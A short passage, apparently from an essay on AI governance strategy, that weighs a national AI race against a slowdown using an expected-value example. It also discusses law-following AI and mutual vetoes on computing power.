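Delaney sets up a similar comparison for states. Slowing the leader down gives people more time to solve alignment but may leave them with a future shared among rivals, and it could start a nuclear war. Suppose somebody values a future led by their own country at 100 and a shared one at 70, and thinks the chance of solving alignment is 50 percent in a race and 80 percent with a slowdown. The race is then worth 50 and a peaceful slowdown 56. If nuclear war is valued at zero, the slowdown is better only if its chance of leading to war is below about 11 percent. Anyone who valued the shared future as highly as their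 own country's leadership would accept a much greater risk of war.

Limiting what systems do causes less of this trouble than limiting how strong they are. Cotra proposes training AIs to obey the law, and such an AI could still help the police shut down a dangerous rival if a court ordered it. Under a mutual veto on computing power, the parties could agree to let one system exceed its usual limit for a particular operation, though the owner of the dangerous system might hold a veto.
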